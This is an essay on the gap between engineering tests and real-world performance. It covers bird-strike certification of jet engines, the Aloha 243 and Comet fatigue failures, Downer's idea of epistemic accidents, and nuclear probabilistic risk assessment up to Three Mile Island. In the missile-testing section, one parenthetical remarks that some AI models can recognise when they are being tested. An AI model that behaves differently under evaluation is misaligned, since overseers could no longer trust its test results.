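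*The Development of a Substitute Artificial Bird* (Budgey 2000) gives figures for two birds relevant to the 1.15 kg test. A plucked herring gull has a density of 0.89 g/cm³ and a diameter of 8.5 cm, while a chicken has a density of 1.04 g/cm³ and a diameter of 8.8 cm. If both bodies are treated as cylinders, a slice of the chicken is (8.8/8.5)² × (1.04/0.89), or 1.25, times as heavy as a slice of the gull of the same thickness. By this measure, the chicken is a harsher test than the gull it stands in for. However, William Langewiesche reports in Smithsonian Magazine's *Strike Out* that engine specialists worry that farm-raised birds are flabby and do less damage than wild birds of the same weight.

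Downer writes that the FAA preferred freshly killed birds because a badly thawed bird may contain ice or have dried out. But engine makers have also used frozen birds. General Electric (GE) tested the engine for the Boeing 787 with four thawed geese, according to Discover's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, Now It's Just a Plane*.

Critics also said that sixteen birds were too few to represent a flock. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, though many presumably never went near an engine. Other critics asked whether a carefully prepared test engine could represent one that had been in service for years. The FAA's guidance, *AC 33.76-1B* (2023), partly addresses this with the idea of a "minimum engine", which is still new but has the least favourable power, temperature and speed that the design allows.

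The pilots' union objected to firing the bird at 200 knots, because aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. By the slice formula, a faster bird makes thicker slices, which seems to support the union. But speed also changes the angle at which the blade meets the bird, and the FAA held that 200 knots was more likely to put the highest stress on the blade's weakest point. The union called this an unproven assumption. Downer concluded that both sides ultimately relied on assumptions that nobody had tested or could test.

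### Real birds and gelatine birds

In the 2007 paper *When the Chick Hits the Fan*, Downer makes the more general claim that regulators have to trade representativeness against reproducibility. A reproducible test gives the same result whoever runs it, so every maker has to meet the same standard. To achieve that, engineers have to hold constant things that vary in nature. A ragged flock of wild geese would be more realistic than a measured volley, but no two makers would face the same test, and an engine might pass one day and fail the next.

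Artificial birds are an extreme case of this trade-off. Engineers mould them from gelatine, usually as cylinders or ellipsoids. They are cheap, clean and all alike, and they fly straight. The obvious objection is that such a simple object can't reproduce a collision with an animal that has bones, wings and hollow spaces.

Budgey, who worked on an artificial bird for a group that included Rolls-Royce, GE and Britain's aviation regulator, replied that a test with a real bird represents only a strike by that particular bird. In service an engine may meet birds of any species, age and condition, so a maker using real birds would have to repeat the test many times to represent them all. His group measured 34 species, from sparrows to swans, usually ten birds of each, and derived a typical density and diameter for a bird of any weight.

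The reply is a good argument against the view that using a real chicken makes the test realistic. It is a weaker argument for modelling the test object on an average bird, because an engine must also survive unusually dense birds. Budgey accounted for this by letting testers copy the densest species near the required weight instead. He also admitted that his designs would need extensive side-by-side tests with real birds before anyone used them for certification. The current American rule accepts substitute objects if the FAA approves them.

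The FAA considered it enough for a test to represent most bird strikes. When it wrote the large-flocking-bird test in 2007, some people wanted the engine run at full takeoff thrust, which they thought might be more severe, and the NTSB asked for a worst-case test. The FAA refused because its target was a rate of catastrophic accidents across the world's fleet. It had chosen the bird weights, speeds, power settings and aim points to cover enough of the possible combinations to meet that target.

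### The sociology of testing

Downer drew on earlier sociologists who had asked what justifies using a test to predict how a technology will perform in use. Trevor Pinch took up the question in a 1993 essay whose title came from the words "testing, one, two, three". A technician who speaks them into a microphone in an empty hall concludes that the microphone will work for the speaker that evening. Pinch called this inference projection. It depends on judging that the two occasions are alike in the ways that matter, although by evening the hall is full of people and the speaker may stand further back. The technician can't get that judgement from the test itself. Pinch also noted that people test after a failure, and then project from the test back to what happened.

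Donald MacKenzie, whose work on missile engineers came up in the first section, followed an argument of this kind in his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by firing them west from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics said that gravity along the untried route might push every warhead off target in the same direction. Repeated shots at Kwajalein could land close together and still reveal nothing about such an error. Defenders answered that they had measured the Earth's gravity well enough to correct for the difference. Nobody could settle the matter by firing missiles at the Soviet Union, so the argument turned on how far to trust the gravity models. The critics also doubted that missiles specially prepared for a test could stand for those waiting in silos. (Engines at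 least behave the same whether or not anyone is testing them, whereas some AI models can recognise a test.)

Harry Collins found a more awkward problem in physics. In the late 1960s, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right answer, but they needed a good detector to find out what the right answer was. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argued that the physicists escaped it by agreeing on whose work to believe, because they could not settle the question from the data alone. They tried to calibrate the bars with electrical pulses of known size, but this assumed that a pulse affected a bar as a gravitational wave would. Engineers who test an engine with gelatine in place of a goose similarly assume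 that both affect the engine in the same way.

The physicist and historian Allan Franklin objected that the physicists had ordinary good reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. For instance, Weber once reported matching signals from two detectors, but the recordings turned out to be about four hours apart because of a time-zone mix-up.

Bird tests have a mild form of the regress. If an engine fails because two birds hit the same blade, Downer reports, the FAA may call the test unrepresentative and allow another. If an engine passes but the birds missed their aim points, the pass may not count. In both cases somebody has to judge the test before judging the engine. But the rule fixes the aim points in advance and engineers can film where the birds go, which leaves less room for argument than Weber's critics had. Engines also later hit real birds in service, which sometimes shows that everyone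 had misjudged the test.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 climbing out of LaGuardia in New York hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. Each engine took in at least two geese, which damaged both cores so badly that the aircraft lost all thrust. The crew landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived.

The flock test already aimed its heaviest bird at the core, but much of that bird may not have reached it. *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), the FAA rule that eventually followed the accident, explains why. A spinning fan throws a bird outwards, away from the core, and throws it further when the fan turns faster or the bird stays in contact with a blade for longer. Modern blades are wide from front to back, which lengthens the contact. Flying faster shortens it. The fan therefore protects the core at full takeoff power and moderate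 speed, but Flight 1549 was flying faster than aircraft do at takeoff, and its fans were turning at about 82% of full speed.

More power makes the test harder for the fan blades but easier for the core. The people who asked for full thrust in 2007 had assumed it made the test harder overall. The beam reasoning failed because the load fell on a different part when the conditions changed.

In the new test, the maker sets the fan to its lowest expected speed for a climb through 3,000 feet and fires one medium bird at 261 knots, aiming for the point that sends the most material into the core. If analysis or testing shows that no bird material would enter the core, the maker has to run a slower test, at 209 knots with the engine at approach idle. At 3,000 feet, a plane flying at 261 knots shows 250 on its airspeed indicator. The pilots' union therefore got the 250 knots it wanted fourteen years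 after Downer described the dispute, although the dispute was about fan blades and the new test uses that speed to check the core.

GE wanted an exemption for the largest engines because industry data from 1999 to 2009 contained no case of one losing power after a bird entered its core. The FAA replied that these engines made fewer than two million flights a year, compared with 12 to 20 million for engines of the A320's size. The rule of three supports the FAA. Ten years without such a loss, at two million flights a year, rule out only rates above about one in 6.7 million flights. At that rate, engines of the A320's size would lose power this way two or three times a year.

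GE also argued that the existing test must be reaching the core, because engineers regularly found bird remains there afterward. The FAA answered that remains also get into the core from birds that hit the inlet's rim or even the aircraft's nose, and that nobody can measure during a certification test how much of the bird went through the core. Similarly, the manufacturers' trade association, AIA (2025), found that one in four inlet strikes leaves bird material in the core, but many of those strikes may have put very little there.

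The old test used the wrong condition, which the new rule corrects. The old test was also too mild for this accident, and the new rule does less to fix that. A bird's energy is ½mv², so the 1.15 kg bird at 261 knots carries about 10,400 joules. The FAA noted that this is of the same order as in the large-flocking-bird test, which engines the size of the A320's don't have to pass. A 3.6 kg Canada goose hitting at Flight 1549's speed carries about 27,000 joules, and each engine ingested at least two. The single-large-bird test uses a heavy bird but allows the engine to stop, which is reasonable only if the other engine keeps running, and a flock can disable both.

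Downer thought that no efficient engine could withstand flocks of large geese, and that an occasional forced landing was probably acceptable if it kept flying affordable. The FAA's estimates suggest that the decision was close even for a medium bird. Over 27 years, at a 7% discount rate, the agency expected benefits of $73.7 million and costs of $64.0 million, and GE thought the cost estimate was too low. The rule applies only to engines whose makers sought certification after it took effect in June 2023, so it doesn't cover the LEAP engines on newer A320s and on the 737 MAX.

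### Southwest Flight 1380 and the LEAP-1B

In April 2018, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 flying from New York to Dallas. Part of the fan cowl, the hinged cover around the engine, tore away and struck the fuselage beside a window. The window came out, the cabin lost pressure, and one passenger died.

A fatigue crack had broken the blade. Fatigue is tested separately, but the blade-release test covers the loss of a blade. The NTSB concluded that the blade had hit the engine's fan case at a place critical to the strength of the cowl. The test rule specifies which blade must break and how fast the engine must be turning, but not where around the case the blade must hit. Its pass criteria concern the casing, fire and the engine mountings. The test applied enough force, but it did not reveal that a blow the engine could absorb could still break up the cowl.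 The NTSB recommended that Boeing find the critical impact points and redesign the cowl.

The LEAP-1B, the engine on the 737 MAX, has a load reduction device intended to limit the damage if a bird strike or a lost blade leaves the fan badly unbalanced. The device separates the fan rotor from the rest of the engine, so that less vibration reaches the airframe. According to ePlaneAI's *NTSB Calls for Increased Attention to CFM Leap Safety System*, oil can then enter the engine's airflow, and smoke can pass into the air the engine supplies to the cockpit and cabin.

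This happened on two Southwest flights in 2023, near Havana in March and after takeoff from New Orleans in December. On the second flight, "acrid white smoke" filled the cockpit so thickly that the captain had trouble seeing the instruments, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*. Regulators had anticipated that an engine could contaminate the cabin, since the engine rules list cabin air toxic enough to incapacitate people among the dangerous effects. But engines are tested on a stand, without the aircraft, so the tests again missed an interaction. Whether smoke hides the instruments depends on the engine, the aircraft's ducts and valves, and what the pilots do.

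In June 2025, the NTSB urged the FAA to make sure that 737 MAX pilots knew about the smoke and how to respond. In its report, *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*, the NTSB also recommended a software change to close an air valve sooner, and asked regulators to check two related engines, the LEAP-1A and LEAP-1C. The FAA agreed and said it would require the permanent fix once the manufacturer had developed it, according to Air Freight News. Boeing planned the update for the first quarter of 2026, according to Mexico Business News in *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26* (2025). Until an aircraft has the new software, its pilots have to limit the smoke themselves by following instructions Boeing added to their handbooks.

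## Aloha Airlines Flight 243 and failures that no test had shown

The reasoning behind the engine tests, that whatever survives a heavy load will survive a lighter one, doesn't always hold for a metal fuselage. A single overload can make the fuselage last longer afterwards, and in the early 1950s this misled the makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner.

### The Comet fatigue test

Cabin air is at a higher pressure than the thin air outside, so an airliner's fuselage swells slightly on every flight and relaxes after landing. After enough flights, cracks start where the stress is highest, a process engineers call fatigue. To find out how long a Comet would last, its maker, de Havilland, repeatedly pressurized a section of fuselage on the ground, and it survived more than 16,000 cycles. In January and April 1954, two Comets that had taken off from Rome broke up in the air, killing everyone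 on board. One had made about 1,300 flights and the other about 900.

De Havilland's engineers had already used the same section for a strength test, at up to twice the normal pressure. The overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched corners. This squeeze offset some of the tension from each later pressurization. Cracks therefore took longer to start than in a Comet in service, where the corners were under more tension. Investigators exposed the weakness by repeatedly pressurizing a whole Comet in a tank of water. It failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

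### How the roof came off

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu with 95 people on board. It had just levelled off at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui with the first rows of passengers sitting in the open. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of about 24 minutes per flight.

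The trouble began in the seams of the plane's skin, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident's lessons. Each panel of skin overlapped the one below it by about three inches. On early 737s, Boeing fastened this lap joint with glue and three rows of rivets, intending the glue to carry the load from the cabin pressure. Workers had to keep the glue at dry-ice temperature until shortly before they used it. If it was too cold when they applied it, water condensed in the joint, and if it warmed up too soon, it started to set early. As a result, the glue held weakly in some parts of the seams and not at all in others.

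Salty moisture got into the gaps and corroded the aluminium, and the corrosion forced the sheets further apart. The rivets then had to carry the load. Boeing had cut the recess for each rivet head through the full thickness of the upper sheet, leaving a sharp edge where stress concentrated. Cracks started at many neighbouring holes in the same row.

Boeing had planned for cracks by reinforcing the skin with strips called tear straps, which divided it into panels about ten inches across. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out without endangering the aircraft. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed no crack could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections.

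The 40-inch limit was based on a single crack. If the rivets were an inch apart, for example, and every hole had a crack on both sides, each crack would meet its neighbour after growing less than half an inch, and the whole row could then open at once. Inspectors can't reliably find a crack shorter than about 0.04 inches, so they would have little time to catch the cracks before they joined.

### What Boeing had tested

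*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes the tests that led people to trust the tear straps. Boeing's engineers expected the largest holes in a fuselage to come from broken engine blades, so they pressurized a section and drove two 15-inch blades through it. The holes were shorter than 40 inches, and the skin flapped open as planned. This was a sensible test of a blade going through sound metal, but the engineers had no reason to include a long row of cracked rivet holes.

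To test for fatigue, Boeing pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design goal of 75,000 flights, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had exceeded that goal but had made only 60% as many flights as Boeing had simulated.

The test fuselage, however, was new, properly glued and dry. At one pressurization every three minutes, engineers can complete 150,000 in about ten months, but they can't reproduce 19 years of exposure to sea air in that time. Boeing later tested an old airframe, when some 737s were approaching their design life. It also performed as predicted, but its seams were well bonded and it had not been flying in Hawaii's sea air.

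### Bad maintenance or a reasonable mistake

The NTSB's 1989 report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance program to detect the damage. It also lists contributing factors: the airline's managers had supervised maintenance poorly, the FAA had evaluated the program badly and had not required inspection of every seam, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had produced a permanent repair.

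There was plenty of evidence against the airline. Fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, and Aloha's aircraft could make one and a half times as many flights between heavy inspections as Boeing had intended. Aloha inspected them every 15,000 hours and Boeing recommended every 20,000, but Aloha's aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed (2 × 15,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1.5). Aloha also split each inspection into 52 pieces, some of which mechanics did overnight on aircraft that had to fly in the morning. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets or similar damage on almost every 737 the airline owned, and two more aircraft were not worth repairing.

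Aloha protested that the aircraft had met every FAA requirement and that the report made the airline's maintenance look unusually bad. The FAA later received reports of cracks from across the 737 fleet, which partly supports Aloha's objection.

Downer thinks the more important question is why a cracked seam led to the loss of the roof, when engineers had good reason to believe it wouldn't. He calls Flight 243 an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false.

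Downer's argument applies beyond Aloha. As with the bird tests, someone has to judge which differences between a test and real use matter, and that judgement rests on other beliefs and other tests. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer (2019) gives the example of a bacterium that a German company had altered to turn crop waste into alcohol. American regulators' standard tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to living soil, the wheat growing in it died within two weeks. The lead researcher later withdrew her claim that regulators had formally approved field trials, so it is unclear how close the bacterium came to release. Downer argues that because nobody can rule out every omission of this kind, some well-founded beliefs will be false, and some of those will cause accidents.

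Downer gives such accidents five properties. Nobody can foresee or entirely prevent them. They are more likely in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience. They tend to recur, because every copy of the design shares the same mistake. The second Comet of 1954 broke up three months after the first, and Downer is sure that other 737s would have failed in the same way if Flight 243 had been lost at sea. Such accidents also overturn engineers' theories, so engineers can learn from them. He contrasts them with Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small failures combine by chance in a way that is unlikely to recur.

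It is hard to dispute that epistemic accidents exist, but the argument doesn't show how common they are or whether a particular accident is one. Downer concedes this and offers Aloha as an illustration that others may want to explain differently. Every belief about a machine is uncertain, so uncertainty alone can't excuse a mistake. Anyone who calls an accident epistemic has to show that the mistaken belief behind it was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and by 1988 they knew a good deal about these seams.

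| Year | Warning and response |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Airlines report corrosion in the seams. Boeing recommends sealing them, which only partly works. |
| 1972 | Boeing stops building glued seams and tells airlines to inspect the existing ones for corrosion. |
| 1974 | Airlines start to report tear straps coming unglued. Boeing adds fatigue cracks to the inspection, though none have yet appeared in service. |
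| 1987 | Cracks have now appeared in four seams. Boeing raises its advice to an alert, but the FAA makes inspection compulsory for only two seams. |

The FAA had ordered airlines to inspect two seams, but Flight 243 failed at a different one, on the left side of the aircraft. The matching seam on the right had already cracked on other 737s, and Boeing's alert covered both sides. An FAA employee testified that the agency had chosen the seams most likely to crack and had also considered how much work the inspections would involve. Boeing had separately evaluated Aloha's maintenance and warned the airline about the "deteriorated condition" of its most-flown 737s, but the FAA's inspector did not see those findings.

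Boeing had told airlines where to look for warning signs, so Downer goes too far when he writes that the signs were visible only in retrospect because engineers did not know to look for them. Investigators found cracks that the required electrical test would have detected, even on a seam that Aloha had inspected under the 1987 order. A passenger saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded Flight 243, but mentioned it only after the accident.

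Downer's account fits the tear straps better, although the reports of loose ones should have made engineers less sure of them. The FAA concludes that people widely knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand the implications. The belief in flapping also weakened the inspections. When regulators and manufacturers set up a special inspection program for older aircraft, they left out the thin fuselage skin because they thought any serious damage to it would be obvious. Aloha's mechanics missed cracks they could have found, and engineers had thought the aircraft could survive a missed crack in that area. The NTSB's explanation and Downer's are therefore compatible.

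Matt Austin, an engineer who specialized in pressure vessels, later proposed a different mechanism. He thought the skin had flapped open as designed, but the rushing air had then carried Lansing into the hole. In his account, her body blocked the hole for an instant, and the sudden stop in the airflow sent a spike of pressure through the cabin that tore off the roof. Engineers call this effect a fluid hammer, and it also makes pipes bang when someone shuts a tap quickly. The NTSB did not adopt the theory.

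Downer mentions the fluid hammer only in a footnote, where he says it would complicate his story without undermining his main point. He is right, but this also shows how little he is claiming when he calls the accident "epistemic". If Austin was right, the tear straps worked, and the false belief was that a small hole in an occupied cabin is harmless. Almost any mechanical explanation involves some false belief, so the label doesn't help anyone choose between explanations.

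Small cracks have linked up unnoticed on another aircraft. In 1998, a Delta technician working on something else noticed two cracks in a Boeing 727. Mechanics took the area apart and found that small cracks from each fastener had joined into a single 20-inch crack. The aircraft had not reached its design goal of 60,000 flights, and no inspection for such cracks was yet compulsory. This case makes the NTSB's mechanism plausible, but it doesn't rule out a fluid hammer on Flight 243.

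### The aviation paradox

Airliners crash less often than they should if reasonable beliefs can fail like this. Nobody can test a system long enough before it enters service to show that it will fail no more than once in a billion hours, yet most airliners have turned out about as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. He argues that regulators really base their predictions on how earlier, similar aircraft have performed, not on tests. They check that the changes in a new aircraft won't make things worse, then expect it to perform about as well as the earlier ones.

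This requires designs to change slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both promised to save fuel. Regulators also need an enormous amount of service experience. Concorde made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, while 737s made about 232 million in the same period. With that many flights, even rare faults show up, and investigators can pass what they learn back to designers. Boeing, for example, keeps a book of such lessons for planning new aircraft. A stable design and a long record are enough for prediction, but engineers need the feedback to make the aircraft safer.

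After Aloha, regulators required corrosion programs, and in 2002 they ordered airlines to replace parts of the old seams. They also required makers of new designs to show by full-scale testing that widespread cracking would not occur within the design life. The NTSB had asked for tests to twice the expected service life, followed by a search for small cracks at many sites. Boeing's half-fuselage had already passed a test of that length, so more pressurization alone would not have been enough.

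The lessons of an accident like Aloha can be narrow. In 2002, a China Airlines 747 broke up over the Taiwan Strait. Workers had repaired its tail 22 years earlier without removing the scratches underneath, and cracks had grown from many points along them. Aloha's cracks had also formed at many sites, though because of bad glue instead of a bad repair. Despite this similarity, Downer wrote in 2010 that nothing like Aloha had happened since.

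Downer tests his theory on Concorde. Its wings, alloys, speed and altitude differed from those of conventional airliners, and one of the 14 in service crashed near Paris in 2000. He concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that, because at 95% confidence, one crash in 50,000 flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 9,000 and one in 2 million.

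It is also unclear how much change counts as slow. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative those engineers are. Without an independent measure of novelty, though, it would be easy to call a design stable because it turned out safe.

Other things have made flying safer too. *Five reasons you can fly in confidence*, a Star Tribune article by a retired airline executive, credits more reliable engines, better weather forecasts and simulator training, along with incident reports and accident investigations. Better forecasts would help even if aircraft designs changed quickly, and Downer's account gives no way to tell how much each factor contributed.

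The Aloha accident also shows a limit to learning from aircraft in service. A thousand aircraft that have each flown for ten years have 10,000 aircraft-years of service between them, but engineers can't learn from that experience what happens in an aircraft's twentieth year. For the oldest aircraft, there is little or no experience with older ones to learn from, and the Aloha 737 was among the oldest in service.

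### Learning from near misses

Accidents are now so rare that airlines would learn very slowly from them alone, so they also study near misses, which are more common. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is designed to protect them from punishment for what they report.

In *Close Calls* (2014), Carl Macrae describes his study of the airline staff who handle such reports. Because the incidents rarely caused harm, the staff judged them by how much protection had been left. Suppose a pilot takes a wrong turn and a controller happens to notice. The incident is serious if no procedure would have caught the mistake. The staff also treated small surprises as signs that the airline might misunderstand its own operation. In Downer's terms, they were looking for false beliefs before an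 accident exposed them.

Reports don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter route could bring helicopters within 75 feet of planes, according to The Independent's *Investigators will detail the causes of the midair collision over Washington*. The FAA had rejected recommendations to move the route after a near miss in 2013, according to CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash*. Investigators concluded that controllers had probably become desensitized to near misses, and FAA employees said managers had discouraged some reports for making the facility "look bad", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. The collision was not an epistemic accident, because people had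 warned of the danger for years.

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the board's hearing on the collision that human error is a consequence of deeper failures, not a cause. She cited James Reason and Nancy Leveson among the scholars behind this view (Homendy, 2026). But in 1989 the board included Aloha's maintenance program in the probable cause and listed the FAA's decisions only as contributing factors. With its present outlook, the board might have divided the same facts differently between probable cause and contributing factors.

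### Is the record weakening?

In November 2026, The New York Times Magazine published "Is Air Travel Getting Less Safe?" by James Fallows, a journalist and private pilot. He wrote that American air travel was still phenomenally safe by every statistical measure, but that the foundations of that record "may be cracking". *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the NTSB took the unusual step of attacking the article in public. The agency accused Fallows of sensationalizing tragedies and distorting its remarks to malign President Trump's administration. It also said that he had wrongly implied the helicopter's pilots were negligent, and had attributed a rule requiring pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience to the NTSB, when the rule came from Congress.

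Daleo found little in the data to suggest that flying had become more dangerous. American civil aviation had 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, down from 6.6 in 2010. But that is 45 per million hours, far above the worldwide airline rate of 1.42 per million flights, so the American figures must mostly reflect private and other small aircraft and are of little use for judging airline safety.

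Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, are more relevant. They fell from 30 per million takeoffs and landings in 2025 to 26 in 2026, up to mid-November. There were 22 of the most serious ones in 2023, 7 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 10 so far in 2026, but counts this small can double or halve by chance.

Crash counts over a few years are even less informative about airline safety. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, a gap of about 16 years. If crashes come independently at an average of one every 16 years, the chance of five years without one is 73%. If the crash rate doubled, the chance would still be 54%. The record could therefore look excellent for years after safety had begun to decline.

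Fallows relied partly on changes to the institutions that keep flying safe, such as the firing of hundreds of FAA employees and cuts to federal advisory panels. If Downer is right that airliners owe their safety to feedback from service, damage to that feedback matters before it shows up in the accident rate. Fallows did not show that the cuts had already made airline flights more dangerous, and the NTSB said it appreciated the resources the administration had given it. But at the January hearing, Homendy had told reporters that there were other "hot spots" for close calls and that she was concerned the FAA was not paying attention to them.

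## Nuclear reactor risk calculations from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

Aviation regulators can check their predictions about a new airliner against millions of flights by similar aircraft, but nuclear regulators have never had such a record. By 1975, America's commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, so officials had to calculate how often one would melt down from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

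The main danger in a reactor is heat. Operators can stop the splitting of uranium atoms within seconds, but the fragments are radioactive and keep producing heat, at first a few percent of the reactor's full output. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel melts. Most of a plant's safety equipment is there to cool the fuel after shutdown.

### A small worked example

An event tree begins with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. In an example with invented numbers, a pipe leaks cooling water once every 100 reactor-years. Emergency cooling should then start by itself, and the operators should leave it running. The cooling fails to start in 2 of every 10,000 leaks, and the operators wrongly turn it off in 1 of every 1,000.

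| Does emergency cooling start? | Do operators leave it running? | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Core safe | About 1 in 100 |
| Yes | No | Core damaged | 1 in 100,000 |
| No | Does not arise | Core damaged | 1 in 500,000 |

The two damaging paths together give about one case of core damage in 83,000 reactor-years.

The figure of 2 in 10,000 comes from a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Where several causes must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one is enough, the analyst adds them, which is accurate enough for small numbers. In this example, either of two pumps can cool the core, and both draw water through a single valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks shut once in 10,000:

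(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0001 = 0.0002

Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic who reassembles both of them wrongly. The probability that both fail for a shared reason is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, which is ten times the result of the earlier multiplication. The system fails in about 12 of every 10,000 leaks instead of 2, and core damage happens about once in 46,000 reactor-years. A third pump would halve the system's failure rate if the pumps were independent, but it reduces the rate by only about 7% if the shared cause disables all three.

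### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. It conceded that nobody knew the true figure or ever would, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

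In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission started a study to calculate the probability of a serious reactor accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. By the time it finished, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by 1980. The stated uncertainty was a factor of five either way, from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

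The study's summary also estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths about once in a million years, which was as rare as a meteorite killing that many Americans. The comparison counted only people who died soon after the accident and left out later cancers.

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), praised the study's use of event trees and fault trees. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. They wrote that a factor of five was too small, but they had no better number. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television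 program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

The worst example Lewis and colleagues gave concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times, so if failures are independent, the probability is one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures have a cause that keeps all the rods out, it is one in a million. Rasmussen's team had no good evidence for choosing between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

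They also objected that the team had analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that many of the others lacked, and this trip made a meltdown after a failed shutdown ten times less likely in the calculation.

Some of the study's errors made reactors look too dangerous. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through control cables, and the operators kept the core cool by improvising. The study gave no credit for such improvisation because nobody knew how to quantify it. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consultants Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error range too small by a factor of 13. The study's critics and defenders therefore agreed that the team had been too sure of its answer, although they disagreed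 about the risk.

In January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. But it told its staff to keep using PRA to compare designs and rank possible accidents, as Lewis and colleagues had recommended.

### Different teams, same system

In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, tested how much a PRA depends on the analyst by having several teams assess the same reactor's backup water supply. The teams' failure probabilities differed by more than a factor of ten. The gap narrowed when the organizers made everyone use the same fault tree, and nearly vanished when they also supplied the same data on components. The differences came mostly from disagreements about which failures to include and how often parts fail, rather than from errors in arithmetic.

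In a later Ispra exercise on operator error, teams got widely different probabilities for the same task, even when they used the same method. This variation matters a great deal for a total like the one in the worked example, where operators turning off the cooling account for almost half of the core damage risk even after the shared pump failures are included.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

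On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the controls sent the signal to close the valve. The operators wrongly took this to mean that the valve had closed.

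At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency cooling came on, but a gauge read so high that the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the flow. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

This sequence is close to the second row of the event tree above. The *Reactor Safety Study* had listed small leaks and operator errors among the main contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report", in the words of the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project.

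The Three Mile Island accident was weaker evidence about the study's core-melt figure. It cast doubt on the central estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year but could not refute it. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the chance of a melt in that time was about 2% if the central estimate was correct, and about 10% at the study's upper limit of one in 4,000.

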